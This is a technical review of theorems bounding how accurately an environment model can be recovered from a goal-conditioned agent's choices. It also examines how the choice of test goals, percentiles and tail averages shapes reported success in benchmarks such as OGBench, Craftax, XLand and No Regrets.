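For the sticky door, with P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/44.1), or about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a guarantee that holds up to a depth of about 5,560. More depth can offset a large δ. An agent that may fall 90% short of the best result still gives a bound of 0.11 if its guarantee extends to depth 442.

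The bound is less informative for rare events. If the door jams once in 100 pushes, the bound at depth 50 is 0.021, about twice the probability of a jam, so an agent could meet the standard without distinguishing the jam from something that never happens. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that goals concerning only the next step reveal nothing about these probabilities. To be perfect at those goals, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

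The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and it applies only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a door's lock and its warning light always change together. The transition probabilities are the same whether the lock controls the light or the light controls the lock, and an agent can reach every goal without knowing which is true. The difference matters once someone disconnects the light. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to altered environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

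### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof relies on goals that force the agent to bet. For the sticky door, the tester could give the robot this goal: "Either turn left now and then have the door open at most k times in 24 pushes, or turn right now and then have it open more than k times in 24 pushes." The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so only its choice of which way to turn first matters.

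A perfect robot bets on the more likely outcome. If the door opens half the time, the chance of at most 11 openings in 24 pushes is 42%, so at k = 11 the robot turns right. The chance of at most 12 openings is 58%, so at k = 12 it turns left. The tester raises k from 0 until the robot switches, then divides that k by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 12/24 = 0.5. Each push adds two sub-goals (be at the door and push, then see the required outcome), and the first turn adds one, so 24 pushes make a goal of depth 49.

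An imperfect robot may switch early or late. With δ = 0.1, it can bet on the less likely outcome only if that outcome is at least 90% as likely as the other. At k = 11 and k = 12 the ratio is 42 to 58, or 72%, so this robot must still switch at exactly 12. The general bound of 0.11 is much wider because it comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance.

For one transition, the proof therefore needs the guarantee to hold on only a small set of goals, about one for each value of k. A full model requires the same queries for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 2,000 combinations, so 24 queries for each come to 48,000 goals. This is still a tiny part of the goal space, since the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, as Cifuentes (2026) notes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under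 Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

### An experiment with agents that break the guarantee

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that do not satisfy the theorem's assumption. They generated a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes per action. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a record of 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then planned with those estimates. They trained ten agents at each of 11 record lengths.

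They then queried the agents with a simpler set of bets, each between an unbroken run of successes and an unbroken run of failures. The querying algorithm used only the agents' choices and had no access to their internal estimates. At every record length and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals. Their worst-case δ was therefore 1, which makes the theorem's bound infinite. The recovered probabilities were nevertheless fairly accurate on average:

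| Steps of training data | Mean error, depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Deeper queries to the same agent soon stop reducing the error. Richens and colleagues report the 1/√n pattern across agents with different amounts of training. For each amount, they found the greatest depth n at which average regret was at most 4%, and the mean error fell roughly as 1/√n.

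The remaining error is about as large as the training data alone would produce. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 pairs of states and actions give about 100 observations of each pair, and an estimate of a 20% probability from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03. So the querying method adds little error. But more training data improves both the agent's performance and its estimates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one on the other. It also doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model acquire one, since all of these agents started with one.

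Low average regret was thus enough to recover a model with low average error, which is useful because testers can estimate average regret by sampling. But the same agents failed completely on some goals, so an accurate recovered model is no evidence that an agent can reach every goal. The model could also have a few large errors despite its mean error of 0.03.

### Whether losses must compound

Lu and colleagues ask whether any realistic agent could keep a worst-case guarantee as goals get deeper. Their Proposition 3.1 covers deterministic policies without memory, which choose each action from only the current state and the goal. If such a policy is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1, its success on some sufficiently deep goal is less than (1−δ) times the best possible.

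The intuition is that small losses multiply. An agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success on each sub-goal achieves about half of the best possible success on a sequence of 69 sub-goals (0.99^69), and less than 1% on a sequence of 459.

In a slightly different proof in the appendix, Lu and colleagues take one goal on which the agent falls short by a share γ, and build a longer goal that requires completing it N times, returning to the starting state in between. They conclude that the agent's success on the longer goal, relative to the best possible, is below (1−γ)^N. The loss compounds with each repetition, even if the agent is perfect at everything else. If the returns count as sub-goals, repeating a one-step goal 69 times gives a depth of 137.

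This argument assumes that the agent acts on every repetition as it does when it receives the short goal alone. A goal-conditioned policy may act differently, because the long goal is a different input. An agent with memory could achieve 99% of the best result on one particular goal and be optimal on all others. This imperfect agent would satisfy a 1% guarantee at every depth.

For agents without memory, the conclusion is true for a simpler reason. The goal "turn left at the junction, come back, and then turn right there" requires two different actions in the same state. A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action at the junction, so it never achieves this goal, although an agent with memory could always achieve it. The memoryless policy therefore fails every guarantee at depth two. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by letting their agents use the full history.

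So the proposition doesn't show that every imperfect agent must fail on deep goals. Errors plausibly still compound in real agents, which often make the same mistake whenever they meet the same sub-goal. This is a good reason to distrust claims that an agent is reliable on goals of any depth.

The proposition also does not rule out a guarantee at a fixed depth. If losses compound evenly, an agent can stay within δ = 0.1 at depth 50 by losing no more than 0.21% per sub-goal. A guarantee with δ = 0.9 can also be informative because, by the same arithmetic, an agent that loses 90% of the best possible success over 442 sub-goals loses only about 0.5% on each.

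### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues propose certifying individual transitions instead of seeking a guarantee for the whole goal space. For example, an agent might have accurate knowledge of the doors on its usual routes and none of the basement, and an operator could then keep it to those routes.

Their probe goals are again bets, but on exact numbers: "Turn left now, and then have the door open exactly r times in n pushes; or turn right now, and then have it open exactly r+1 times." A perfect robot turns left when P is below (r+1)/(n+1) and right when it is above. With 24 pushes, its switching point places P in one of 25 intervals of width 0.04, and the midpoint is off by at most 0.02. For an agent with δ below 0.5, the bound is

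|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δP(1−P) / (1−2δ)

Here n counts pushes, so the depth of the goal is 2n+1. For the sticky door, with 24 pushes and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.025 + 0.031, or about 0.056. That is roughly half the bound of Richens and colleagues for the same number of pushes. As n grows, only the 0.025 term shrinks, because the 0.031 term depends on δ and not on n.

Lu and colleagues summarize this bound as O(1/n) + O(δ) and contrast it with the 1/√n rate of the earlier theorem. However, Richens and colleagues also derived a rate of O(δ/√n) + O(1/n) for small δ and large n, in which the δ term vanishes as n grows. The new probes therefore have an advantage mainly on shorter goals.

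To issue a certificate, the tester works out which values of P are consistent with each of the agent's bets and checks whether the true P is among them. The tester must therefore already know the true P or have a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data. Otherwise, the method can't detect a consistent mistake. A robot that wrongly models the door as having a 70% chance of opening would switch as cleanly as an accurate robot, but at the wrong point.

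Lu and colleagues support this point with a further theorem about agents that perform badly on a set of goals. The same behaviour could look good in a different environment, so behaviour alone can't show which environment the agent is in. Their formula gives a minimum distance between the two environments, which can be small. Suppose the standard allows a 10% shortfall, and an agent falls 50% short on goals of depth 100 that a perfect agent always achieves. Some transition probability must then differ between the two environments by at least 0.2 percentage points.

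The certificate also covers less than "bounded on these goals" suggests, because the algorithm uses only the agent's first action. A robot that made every bet correctly and then drove away from the door would pass.

Lu and colleagues tested the filter in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using ten agents that had each learned from 4,000 random steps. With δ = 0.1, the filter certified 46% of the sampled transitions at n = 25, 29% at n = 100 and 25% at n = 400. With δ = 0.01, the shares were 26%, 7% and 3%. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, partly because the filter compares estimates with the true probabilities and rejects inaccurate ones.

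Lu and colleagues' larger demonstration used a maze of 25 by 25 cells and an agent that had learned from 30,000 random steps. They ran the filter with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, and placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent, which planned shortest paths with its learned model, reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but it ran into walls and got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. They show this with example paths and don't give success rates. They also don't compare the filter with a simple count of how often the random walk had visited each cell, which might have predicted the same failures.

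Results from an Atari-based environment fit the theory less well. With δ = 0.01, the reported mean error rose from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100, although the theorem's bound at n = 100 is below 0.008. If those figures refer to certified transitions, they are larger than the theorem allows. Lu and colleagues nevertheless say the results support their main qualitative claims.

### Agents that randomize, and average regret

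Other work from 2026 relaxes the assumptions of the original theorem. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5. The limit is necessary for this kind of query, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn wins half its bets. That is always at least half of the best possible success, and it reveals nothing about the door. The table compares the three bounds for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1:

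| Number of pushes | Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | Lu and colleagues, deterministic agent | Cifuentes, agent may randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.194 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.079 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

Lu and colleagues have the tightest bound up to about 240 pushes, and Richens and colleagues have the tightest one after that.

Cifuentes also shows that, for deterministic agents, bets between two sequences of events are enough, with an error that shrinks as (log n)/n. These bets are between unbroken runs, like those in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, and long runs almost never happen. If the door opens half the time, the chance of 24 openings in a row is about one in 17 million. A guarantee about such a goal is mathematically clear, but no tester could check it by running the robot.

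Cifuentes also extends the proof to agents that can't see the full state. One consequence is that, after the opening bet, moving at random is an optimal way to complete the goals, because they have no deadline. An agent can even achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, as it does in most practical tests.

The experiment's finding about average regret now has a proof behind it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average over the either-or goals, and derives a limit on the average error of the recovered model. The limit holds for agents that randomize, and it tolerates complete failure on some goals. It has the form

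mean error ≤ t/√n + (average regret)/c + a remainder of order 1/n

where t and c depend on how clear-cut a bet has to be before the proof uses it. If the proof uses only bets whose likelier side has at least a 75% chance, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With 100 attempts and an average regret of 4%, the two main terms add up to about 0.23. Richens and colleagues measured much smaller errors, so the formula is very cautious. It also limits only the average error, so any single transition could still be badly wrong.

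These results all concern agents that receive an explicit goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines agents that have to infer the task from experience. Any information these agents have about the world must be in their memory.

### Using the proofs in a test

To confirm that an agent is bounded, a tester would need many runs, as in any worst-case test. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the proof uses 48,000 goals of 24 attempts each. By Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, estimating the success rate on all of them to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 2,900 runs per goal, or 139 million runs in total. The tester would also need the best possible success rate on each goal, which depends on the true transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues can recover a model without knowing those probabilities, but checking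 that the agent meets their assumption requires knowing them. In this respect, their method depends on outside knowledge as much as the certificates of Lu and colleagues do.

Refuting a guarantee takes far less testing. If the tester knows that the door opens half the time, and the robot turns left at k = 11, the robot has chosen a 42% chance of success over a 58% chance. It can achieve at most 72% of the best possible result, so a claim of δ = 0.1 is false. The tester learns this from one choice, before the robot has pushed the door. Passing all the queries would not prove the guarantee. It would show that the robot's policy contains accurate odds for the door, but the robot could still fail to find its way to room 214.

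## Simulated benchmarks: how the choice of test goals changes the average

Testers can run enough attempts in a simulator to measure an agent's average success on their chosen goals very precisely. The choice of goals then affects the average more than noise does. Some benchmark designers draw test goals at random from a range of coordinates or spread them over a grid. Others take them from recordings of earlier behaviour or write a list by hand. Every method leaves out some goals and gives extra weight to others, so the same agent can have very different averages under different methods.

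### One robot, three averages

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a round exhibition hall with a radius of 30 metres and a dock at the centre. It succeeds 95% of the time on near goals (within 10 metres of the dock), 70% of the time on middle goals (10 to 20 metres) and 20% of the time on far goals. Its average success rate depends on the share of test goals in each group.

| How the tester picks goals | Near | Middle | Far | Average success |
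|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly over the floor | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | 45% |
| Five fixed goals: one near, two middle, two far | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 55% |
| From recordings of mostly short trips | 4/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 90% |

The uniform draw gives the lowest score because more than half of the floor lies over 20 metres from the dock. If the tester draws coordinates from the 60-metre square around the hall, the average drops to 35%, since about 21% of that square is outside the walls.

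The choice of test goals can also change which robot scores higher. A second robot, with success rates of 80%, 75% and 40% in the three goal groups, averages 56% on uniform draws, compared with 45% for the first robot. On the five fixed goals, it averages 62%, compared with 55%. On the recorded trips, however, it averages 79%, compared with 90% for the first. If the tester publishes the three group rates, an operator can weight them by how often visitors request trips in each group.

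### Uniform draws and grids

Drawing goals uniformly from a coordinate range leaves none out, but it can include impossible goals, which lower the score. In one setting from Florensa and colleagues, the agent could reach only a fifth of the square, so even a perfect agent would average 20% success.

Castanet and colleagues use a grid with 30 valid test goals in each cell, which removes this effect and so raises the score. The grid keeps roughly the same weighting by area as a uniform draw, but the estimate is more precise because the number of goals in each cell is fixed. Suppose a maze has 25 equal cells, and the agent always succeeds in 20 of them and always fails in the other five. The estimated average has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 750 random goals, but is exactly 80% every time with 30 goals in each cell.

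A grid also maps where the agent fails, but only coarsely. Thirty successes out of 30 goals sampled in a cell show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent's average success rate there is above 90%. If the agent fails in a region covering 1% of the cell, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 goals fall in that region.

A map of the places an agent has visited doesn't show whether it can reach them on request. Castanet and colleagues make this point about earlier training methods that record every goal the agent has achieved, whatever it was aiming for at the time. An agent that often wanders into a room by accident may still fail to go there when asked, in which case counting visited cells would overstate its controllability.

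### Goals from recorded trajectories

A tester can guarantee that every goal is possible by taking it from a recording, since the recorded run already reached it. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform that supports this kind of test. The platform picks a moment in a recorded run, puts the simulator in that state, and gives the agent a later image from the same run as its goal. In the paper's main experiments, the goal image comes 25 steps after the starting point, and the agent has 50 steps to reach it.

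However, the test leaves out every goal more than 25 steps ahead and anything the recorded behaviour never did. Both omissions usually raise the score. The longest point-maze task in OGBench, a benchmark discussed below, takes about 600 steps, so a 25-step test would cover only about 4% of the route.

The source of the recordings matters too. Maes and colleagues used Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into position, to test agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. They took starts and goals from either expert runs or runs of random actions.

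| Planning agent | Goals from expert runs | Goals from random runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 50.8% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% |

The recorded runs reached all of these goals, in the same number of steps in both tests. However, the agents had trained on expert runs, so the random runs put them in unfamiliar situations. DINO-WM nearly matched the best agent on expert runs but came far behind both others on random ones. Because the starting states changed along with the goals, the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop is due to the goals alone.

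The gap is even larger for goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, a method that trains an agent to copy recorded actions. The method scored 84% in the platform's test on a cube-moving task from OGBench, but between 0% and 16% on the various cube tasks in OGBench's own tests, where the designers fixed the goals by hand. The choice of goals probably explains part of this gap, because copying recorded actions works best when the goal lies a short way ahead on a recorded path. It may not explain all of it, because the two implementations also process images differently.

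Maes and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's score on recorded goals with its score on goals that the environment generates. A large gap suggests that the agent depends on staying close to its training data. Their own planning experiments use only recorded goals, so they don't report this gap.

### Five fixed goals

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a few goals chosen by hand. It tests agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings and then have to reach goals in mazes, move objects with a robot arm, or draw pictures. Each task has five pairs of starts and goals, which the simulator varies slightly between attempts. The agent attempts each goal 50 times at each of three points near the end of training, making 750 attempts in all. The published score is the average over the five goals and eight training runs, or four runs for agents that see only images.

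Park and colleagues also publish the results for each goal. The table shows success rates, in percent, for four training methods that steer a point through a large maze.

| Goal | GCIVL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 95 | 42 | 83 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 31 | 2 |
| 3 | 98 | 40 | 78 | 88 |
| 4 | 0 | 96 | 24 | 72 |
| 5 | 53 | 96 | 20 | 46 |
| Published average | 45 | 86 | 39 | 58 |

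GCIVL averages 45% across five goals. It almost always reaches one, reaches two fairly often and never reaches the other two. CRL has a lower average, but it reaches every goal at least 20% of the time. Ranking the methods by their worst goal moves CRL from last place to second.

The ranking by average also depends on which goals the designers picked. If the test used only goals 1 and 3, GCIVL would lead with 87%, and QRL would drop from first place to third with 68%. The published margin of 5 points on GCIVL's average covers only variation between training runs. If the five goals were a random sample from the maze, results this uneven would give a standard error of about 20 points.

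Even for a single goal, the average can combine very different training runs. QRL's 40% on goal 3 has a standard deviation of 50 points across the eight runs, which is close to the largest possible. Some of the trained agents must therefore reach the goal nearly every time, and others almost never. An operator would get one of these agents, and its success rate is unlikely to be near 40%.

GCIVL also averages 45% in another maze, where holes in the floor send the agent to a random exit and one of the three exits is a dead end. Its success rates on the five goals there are 33%, 49%, 46%, 49% and 48%. The two mazes give a real example of the difference between agents A and B. If attempts are independent, a second try would raise the average to about 69% in the maze with holes, but to at most 54% in the ordinary maze, because two of the goals there would stay at zero.

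### How the designers' choices set the score

For each type of task, Park and colleagues aimed to include at least one version on which the best existing method succeeds 20 to 30% of the time. This makes the benchmark sensitive to progress, since a task that every method solves or every method fails doesn't show which methods are better. But a score of 25% on such a task partly reflects the difficulty the designers were aiming for, so it isn't an estimate of the share of all possible goals that the agent can reach.

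The button puzzles show how far a hand-picked set of goals can be from a uniform draw. A robot arm must turn a grid of coloured buttons into a target pattern, and each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. Pressing a button twice has no effect and the order of presses doesn't matter, so a solution is a set of buttons to press. The largest grid has 24 buttons, so there are about 16.8 million possible patterns and equally many sets of buttons. Every pattern is reachable, so each has exactly one solution, and only one pattern requires pressing all 24 buttons. A random pattern requires 12 presses on average.

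At least one of the five test goals for this grid requires all 24 presses. That goal therefore counts for at least a fifth of the score, although a uniform draw would pick it only once in 16.8 million tries. If longer solutions are harder, including it lowers the score.

The puzzle with 16 buttons has the opposite problem. Only one pattern in 16 is reachable from any start, so even a perfect agent would average about 6% on uniformly drawn patterns. Park and colleagues made sure that all five test goals are solvable, and the best method scored 26% on them with the main set of recordings.

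The success rule also checks only positions. In the mazes it checks the agent's position, and in the cube tasks it checks the cubes' positions but not their orientations. An attempt ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, so an agent that would have run past it still gets full credit. An operator therefore can't tell from the score whether the agent would stay there.

### The case for a small fixed set

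Testing on five fixed goals takes far fewer attempts than mapping a whole maze. Fixed goals also make comparisons fair, because every method faces the same goals and the ranking can't depend on which ones each method happened to draw.

For the same reason, researchers can change one thing at a time. Park and colleagues trained the same methods on a second set of recordings from the large point maze, this one containing only short trips. To reach a distant goal, an agent has to combine several of these trips into a longer route. On the same five goals, QRL's average fell only from 86% to 84%, while HIQL's fell from 58% to 13% and CRL's from 39% to zero. Because the goals stayed the same, the drops must come from the training data and how each method uses it.

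Hand-picked goals can also test skills that random goals would miss. Some of the cube tasks require stacking blocks or swapping their places. If a tester placed each block uniformly at random, one would almost never land exactly on top of another, so very few goals would require stacking. Another task requires the arm to unlock a drawer, open it, put a cube inside and close it.

These advantages support claims about which method does better on the listed goals and whether an agent has a particular skill. They don't support a claim that an agent can reach 86% of the maze, or that there are no goals it fails to reach. The comparisons also become less reliable if researchers keep adjusting their methods to improve results on those five goals. For a version of the benchmark in which each agent trains on a single goal, Park and colleagues suggest adjusting the settings on one goal and checking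 them on the other four.

### A long list of named goals

A benchmark can also list its whole goal space and test every goal. Matthews and colleagues did this for the survival game Craftax, which generates a new world for each attempt. A fixed location would mean nothing in a new world, so they defined goals as conditions, such as holding three pieces of wood or standing to the left of a cow. They wrote 512 goals for the full game and 136 for a simpler version, Craftax-Classic.

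Success rates for every goal were published for one version of Dual LEO, which trains LEO alongside a standard goal-conditioned network. In the simpler game, the mean over the 136 goals is about 75%, but few goals have a success rate close to that. The agent reaches 93 goals at least 90% of the time and never reaches 28, with only 15 in between. For example, it almost always collects wood but never obtains iron.

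In the full game, the average success rate over all 512 goals is about 18%. Roughly two-thirds of the goals have a success rate of zero after rounding, so the median and the average over the worst half are both zero. But more than 60 goals have a success rate of at least 90%.

The longer list includes all 136 goals from the simpler game, so readers can separate the effect of the harder game from the effect of the longer list.

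| Game | Goals included in the average | Number of goals | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | all | 136 | about 75% |
| Full Craftax | those shared with Craftax-Classic | 136 | about 60% |
| Full Craftax | those only in the full game | 376 | about 3% |
| Full Craftax | all | 512 | about 18% |

The average is 57 points lower in the full game. About 15 points come from worse results on the same goals. For example, success at holding exactly one piece of coal falls from 98% to 57%. The other 42 points come from adding 376 goals that the agent hardly ever reaches. A reader who sees only the two averages could conclude that the agent had lost most of its abilities.

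Every goal on the list is tested, but the designers chose which goals to include. The list includes 108 goals for holding ten or more of an item, such as 95 to 99 arrows, and the agent almost never reaches most of them. Without these 108 goals, the average would rise from about 18% to about 23%. Goals for standing next to something come in sets of four, one for each direction, and the four success rates are usually almost identical. These sets make up 264 of the 512 goals, so the average counts each of 66 objects and creatures four times.

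Similar goals can also have very different success rates. The agent holds exactly two arrows 81% of the time and exactly four 69% of the time, but exactly one or three only 1% of the time, probably because the game hands out arrows in pairs. A tester who tried only two, four, six and eight arrows would report an average of 42%, while one who tried one, three, five and seven would report less than 1%. A smoothness assumption would fail badly here, even though the goals are ordered along a single dimension.

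Some of the goals with zero success may be impossible in practice. Success by another training method would show that a goal is possible, but Matthews and colleagues report that many goals in the full game were not achieved by any method they tried.

In Craftax the agents also train on the test goals, so changing the goals changes the agent. A standard agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, beat LEO on the simpler game's 136 goals but lost to it on the full game's 512. To test whether the number of goals was responsible, Matthews and colleagues trained both agents on random subsets of the full game's goals. PPO's average fell steadily as the subsets grew, while LEO's levelled off beyond about 150 goals.

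Success on individual goals didn't always move in the same direction as the average. Success at making a stone pickaxe tended to rise with the number of goals, probably because practising other goals led the agents to discover the steps it requires. A longer list of goals can therefore lower an agent's average while making it better at a goal the operator cares about.

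## Large task collections scored by percentile and by group

A benchmark can publish a success rate for each goal when it has five goals, or even 512. Few readers would study such a list for ten thousand tasks, so researchers with collections of that size need a summary. Several report a low percentile, an average over the worst tasks, or separate results for groups of tasks, instead of the plain average or the minimum.

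### The case against both extremes

DeepMind researchers made the fullest early argument for percentiles in 2021, in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They tested agents in XLand, a collection of simulated games in which up to three players move around a 3D landscape and handle coloured objects. An XLand task combines a landscape, a goal for each player, and the programs that control the other players. The agent receives its own goal as input but doesn't see the other players' goals. A single goal might be met either by holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one or by keeping an opponent in view. A task lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a point for each step on which its goal is met. With three alternatives per goal and three conditions in each alternative, XLand allows more than 10^37 different two-player games.

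High-scoring tasks dominate a plain average of points, because the best possible total on one task can be many times the best on another. Rescaling each task fixes this, but the average still hides rare failures. A single impossible task also still keeps the minimum score at zero, so researchers can't use the minimum to track progress. The XLand team wanted agents that fail completely on few tasks and are competent on many, and they preferred broad ability to narrow expertise. They argued that no single number captures all of this.

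### Normalised percentiles

Their alternative has four steps:

1. Measure the agent's average points on each game over many landscapes, against the mix of co-players that gives it the lowest result.
2. Divide by the best result that any known agent, or mix of agents, achieves on that game under the same conditions.
3. Sort these normalised scores from lowest to highest.
4. Report the percentiles from 0 to 50, which makes 51 numbers.

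Suppose an agent earns 90, 300, 0, 45 and 240 points on five games, and the best known results are 100, 600, 50, 50 and 300. Its normalised scores are 90%, 50%, 0%, 90% and 80%. The 0th percentile is the minimum, 0%, and the 50th is the median, 80%. The agent scores above zero on four of the five games, so its "participation" is 80%.

Stopping at the median prevents narrow experts from scoring well. An agent that masters 49% of the games and fails the rest scores zero at every reported percentile. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at all 51 percentiles and better at one or more.

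### A test set built from equal groups

A few thousand tasks drawn at random could easily miss unusual kinds of game. The XLand team therefore sorted games into groups by two properties, which they computed from the rules before any agent played.

Competitiveness is the share of situations in which at least one player doesn't score, counting only those in which another player does. It is 0 if all players have the same goal. It is 1 in hide and seek, because the seeker scores when it can see the hider and the hider scores otherwise. Balance measures whether one side has a built-in advantage. It is the largest overlap between the players' goals that recolouring the objects in them can produce, assuming that a purple sphere is as easy to pick up as a yellow one. Hide and seek has a balance of only 1/3. A game in which each player has to bring the same cube to its own base is just as competitive,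 but its balance is 1 because the two goals differ only in colour.

The team put equal numbers of games in each combination of competitiveness and balance. Within each combination, they spread the games evenly over the number of alternatives and conditions in a goal. They removed trivial games, in which the agent's behaviour makes no difference to its score. The landscapes ranged from simple to complicated, with some extra ones with rare features such as central islands and narrow doorways. This produced 1,678 landscape-game pairs. The agent played each pair with seven different co-players, including one that never moves and one that acts at random, for 11,746 tasks in all.

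Those tasks are not independent, since each pair of landscape and game appears in seven of them. If half of the variance in scores lies between pairs, the design effect is 4, and the test set provides about as much information as 2,900 independent tasks.

### How the low percentiles moved

The team trained five generations of agents, and each new generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations trained to get a nonzero score on as many tasks as possible, and the later ones trained to earn points.

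| Best agent after | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The 10th percentile rose by 59 points, to 82%. This was a much larger rise than the median's, so most of the improvement was on tasks that the earlier agent had done badly. But the final agent still scored nothing on 5% of tasks, which is half of the worst tenth, and at most 82% on the other half, so its average over the worst tenth is at most 41%. Participation is also an easy standard to meet, because an agent participates in a task if its goal is true for even one time step.

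The researchers examined the tasks with zero scores and concluded that all were impossible. Most required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and one had a physics bug that put an object out of reach. Without these tasks, participation was 100%. That judgement is plausible, but the team made it after seeing which tasks the agent had failed. One of their 42 hand-written tasks also suggests that the agent was weak at getting other players to do things. It had to get another player onto a certain floor, which was possible because that player was programmed to follow the agent. The agent never succeeded at first, but did so consistently after 30 minutes of extra training on the task.

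In another experiment directly relevant to steering, the team took 500 simple tasks from the test set, let the agent pursue one goal for a while, and then switched it to a different goal. The agent did almost exactly as well on the second goal as when it had started with that goal.

The agent's normalised scores were higher on more competitive games and on goals with more conditions. The team describes this as the agent improving most over the reference agents in the hardest parts of XLand. The higher scores don't show that those games were easy for the agent, because a normalised score can also be high when the reference agents do poorly.

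### The 20th percentile on 1,000 tasks

Two years later, in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) reported one or two numbers instead of the 51. Their version of XLand adds rules such as "when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears". Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment over several tries. The team tested the agent on 1,000 tasks, generated the same way as the training tasks but without reusing any game. To normalise the scores, they trained a copy of the agent further on the test tasks and recorded its best result on each.

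They usually summarized the results by the 20th percentile. If that is 0.5, the agent gets at least half of the reference score on 800 of the 1,000 tasks. It could score just under 0.5 on all of the other 200 or zero on all of them, so its average over the worst fifth could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

The statement about the better 80% does extend to new tasks, but only those from the same generator. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a tester can be 95% confident that at most about 24% of such tasks would score below the observed 20th percentile. The 2021 XLand test set doesn't support this inference for XLand as a whole, because its designers gave extra weight to rare kinds of game.

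The Adaptive Agents Team chose a percentile to reward coverage of many tasks over large gains on a few outliers, and they report that their conclusions hold for a range of percentiles. The size of an effect can still depend on the percentile. Larger models improved the median, but they made a particularly big difference to the 20th percentile, as did a larger pool of training tasks.

### Averages over the worst levels

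A tail average includes the tasks that a percentile leaves out. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, used this average to test agents in mazes and in a simulation of a wheeled robot that steers by laser range readings. Each level has its own layout, starting point and goal. They argued that the usual test, a few hand-designed levels, is arbitrary and doesn't measure an agent's robustness in the worst solvable cases.

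The testers start with 10,000 random levels on which the goal is reachable. The agent attempts each level 10 times, and the testers select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates (100 levels when α = 1). To remove the effect of bad luck on the lowest scores, they run the agent again on these levels and report only the new results.

Retesting has a smaller bias in the other direction. Some levels scored among the worst in the first run only through bad luck, and they push the retested average up. On average, the true value therefore lies between the first-run figure and the higher retested figure, or equals one of them. Publishing both gives readers a rough range for the true value.

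Rutherford and colleagues found that tail averages could distinguish training methods that scored similarly on other measures. In the single-robot simulation, all methods had similar average success over the full set of levels, but their own method, which trains on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always, did better over a wide range of tails. In the mazes, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed levels, but their method did clearly better on the worst random levels.

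Each agent's tail average is taken over its own worst levels, so two agents with equal averages may fail on different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared each pair of methods level by level, counting how many levels one method solves x% of the time and the other y%. An operator with both agents could use such a comparison to decide which one to use where.

### Tail scores in 2025 and 2026

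Researchers have since reused and modified this procedure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) applies it to ten training runs per method. In two of three test environments, the tail averages largely agreed with the ordinary results. In the third, a set of mazes, one method was far ahead of the others on the tail averages but not on the ordinary averages.

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. Here the environments vary, and success means walking a set distance without falling. Their tail score is the average over the worst 25% of 2,048 random terrains. Each robot attempts every terrain eight times, in two passes of four. The researchers use the first pass to find the worst quarter and the second to score it, then swap the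 passes and combine the results. Using the same pass for both steps would make the score too low. They calculate that if the true success rate were 50% on every terrain, a single pass of four attempts would put the worst quarter at 19%.

On four of the five robots, every leading method in the tail was also a leading method on average, so high averages did not come from trading away success on the hardest terrains. The tail covered a quarter of all terrains, though, so failures confined to 1% of terrains would barely affect its average. On the fifth robot, even the best method succeeded on only 18% of the terrains. A tail average can't exceed the overall average, so the methods' tail averages could differ only slightly.

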